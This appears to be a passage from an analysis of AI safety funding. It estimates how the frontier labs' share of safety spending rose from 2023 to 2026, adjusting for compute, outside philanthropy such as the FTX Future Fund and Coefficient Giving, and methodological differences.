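The four companies account for $32 million of the $125 million total, or 26%. One of them, Conjecture, isn't a frontier lab, and moving its $3 million to the outside total lowers the labs' share to 23%.

The table leaves out some outside money. It excludes the UK's £100 million because the government announced it for several years of work. If the government spent a fifth of that in 2023, or about $25 million, the labs' share would fall from 23% to 19%. McAleese also left out a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received in 2021. Spread over ten years, the donation would add $67 million to 2023 and cut the labs' share from 23% to 15%, though much of the money would have paid for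 advocacy.

The more serious gap is in the 2023 figure for the labs. McAleese priced their researchers as if they worked at nonprofits, so his $32 million includes very little compute. Compute makes up most of the lab spending behind the current estimate of 79%. Comparing the two requires a 2023 estimate that also counts the labs' compute.

If Anthropic used its disclosed 6% of R&D compute for safety in 2023, that compute cost about $13 million. OpenAI's yearly cloud bill was $16 billion at the end of 2025. It had about a seventeenth as many chips two years earlier, so its 2023 bill may have been about $1 billion. If half of that went to R&D and 2% of R&D compute went to safety, as in the 2026 estimate, OpenAI spent $10 million on safety compute. Assuming DeepMind spent the same amount as OpenAI, the total for the three labs was $33 million.

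The 79% also compares the labs with outside research alone, while McAleese's figures include grants for policy work and training. Applying Coefficient Giving's 45% share for technical research to the philanthropic funding in the 2023 table leaves $51 million of outside research, including Conjecture's.

| Step | Labs | Outside | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from McAleese's figures | $32 million | $93 million | 26% |
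| Conjecture moved outside | $29 million | $96 million | 23% |
| Lab safety compute added | $62 million | $96 million | 39% |
| Outside spending limited to research | $62 million | $51 million | 55% |
| 2026, by the same rules | $2,400 million | $652 million | 79% |

More than half of the increase from 26% to 79%, 29 points out of 53, comes from the change of method. The other 24 points are an estimate of how much the share actually rose between 2023 and 2026.

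Almost all of the real increase comes from compute. On these assumptions, the labs' safety compute grew about 67-fold, while outside research spending grew 13-fold and the labs' staff costs grew sevenfold. Without compute, the labs' share of spending fell from 23% to 14% if the outside total includes all safety work, or from 36% to 23% if it includes only research. Part of the growth in staff costs comes from a different assumption about cost per researcher, which is $1 million in the 2026 estimate and was $400,000 to $600,000 in McAleese's.

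### FTX and the growth of philanthropy

The baseline year, 2023, was also unusual for donors. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its charitable Future Fund, which McAleese estimates gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. FTX went bankrupt on November 11, and many recipients of grants made after August 11 had to return the money.

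In about six months, the fund had given more than two thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. If it had continued at around $60 million a year and no other donor had given less, the labs' share of 2023 spending would have been 16% instead of 23% without compute, and 28% instead of 39% with compute. Outsiders were therefore short of money in 2023, so the later growth in philanthropy looks a little faster when measured from that year than it would from a normal year.

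Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, increased its AI safety funding from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The later figures include security and fieldbuilding, which the 2023 figure may not fully cover, but that difference in scope can't explain the projected twentyfold rise.

Money like this takes time to turn into researchers. If outside groups eventually spent $652 million a year on researchers costing $500,000 each, they would employ about 1,300, roughly twice the current estimate. The labs would then need about 325 researchers to make up 20% of the field, double the middle estimate of how many they have now.

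McAleese also counted grants in full in the year funders awarded them, whereas the 2026 outside total spreads Coefficient's grants over two years and counts some announced targets at less than their full amount. Applying his method to 2026, with all outside safety work included, puts the labs' share at 57%, still well above the 39% for 2023. Without compute, their share is 10%, an even steeper fall from 23%.

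The rise in the labs' share of total spending would disappear only if they had devoted about 13% of their R&D compute to safety in 2023, instead of the 3% or so assumed here. OpenAI promised 20% to one team that year, but people familiar with the team said it never received close to that much. Errors in the 2026 figures are also unlikely to turn the rise into a fall. Even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind used no compute for safety in 2026, the labs would still account for 68% of research spending, compared with 55% in 2023.
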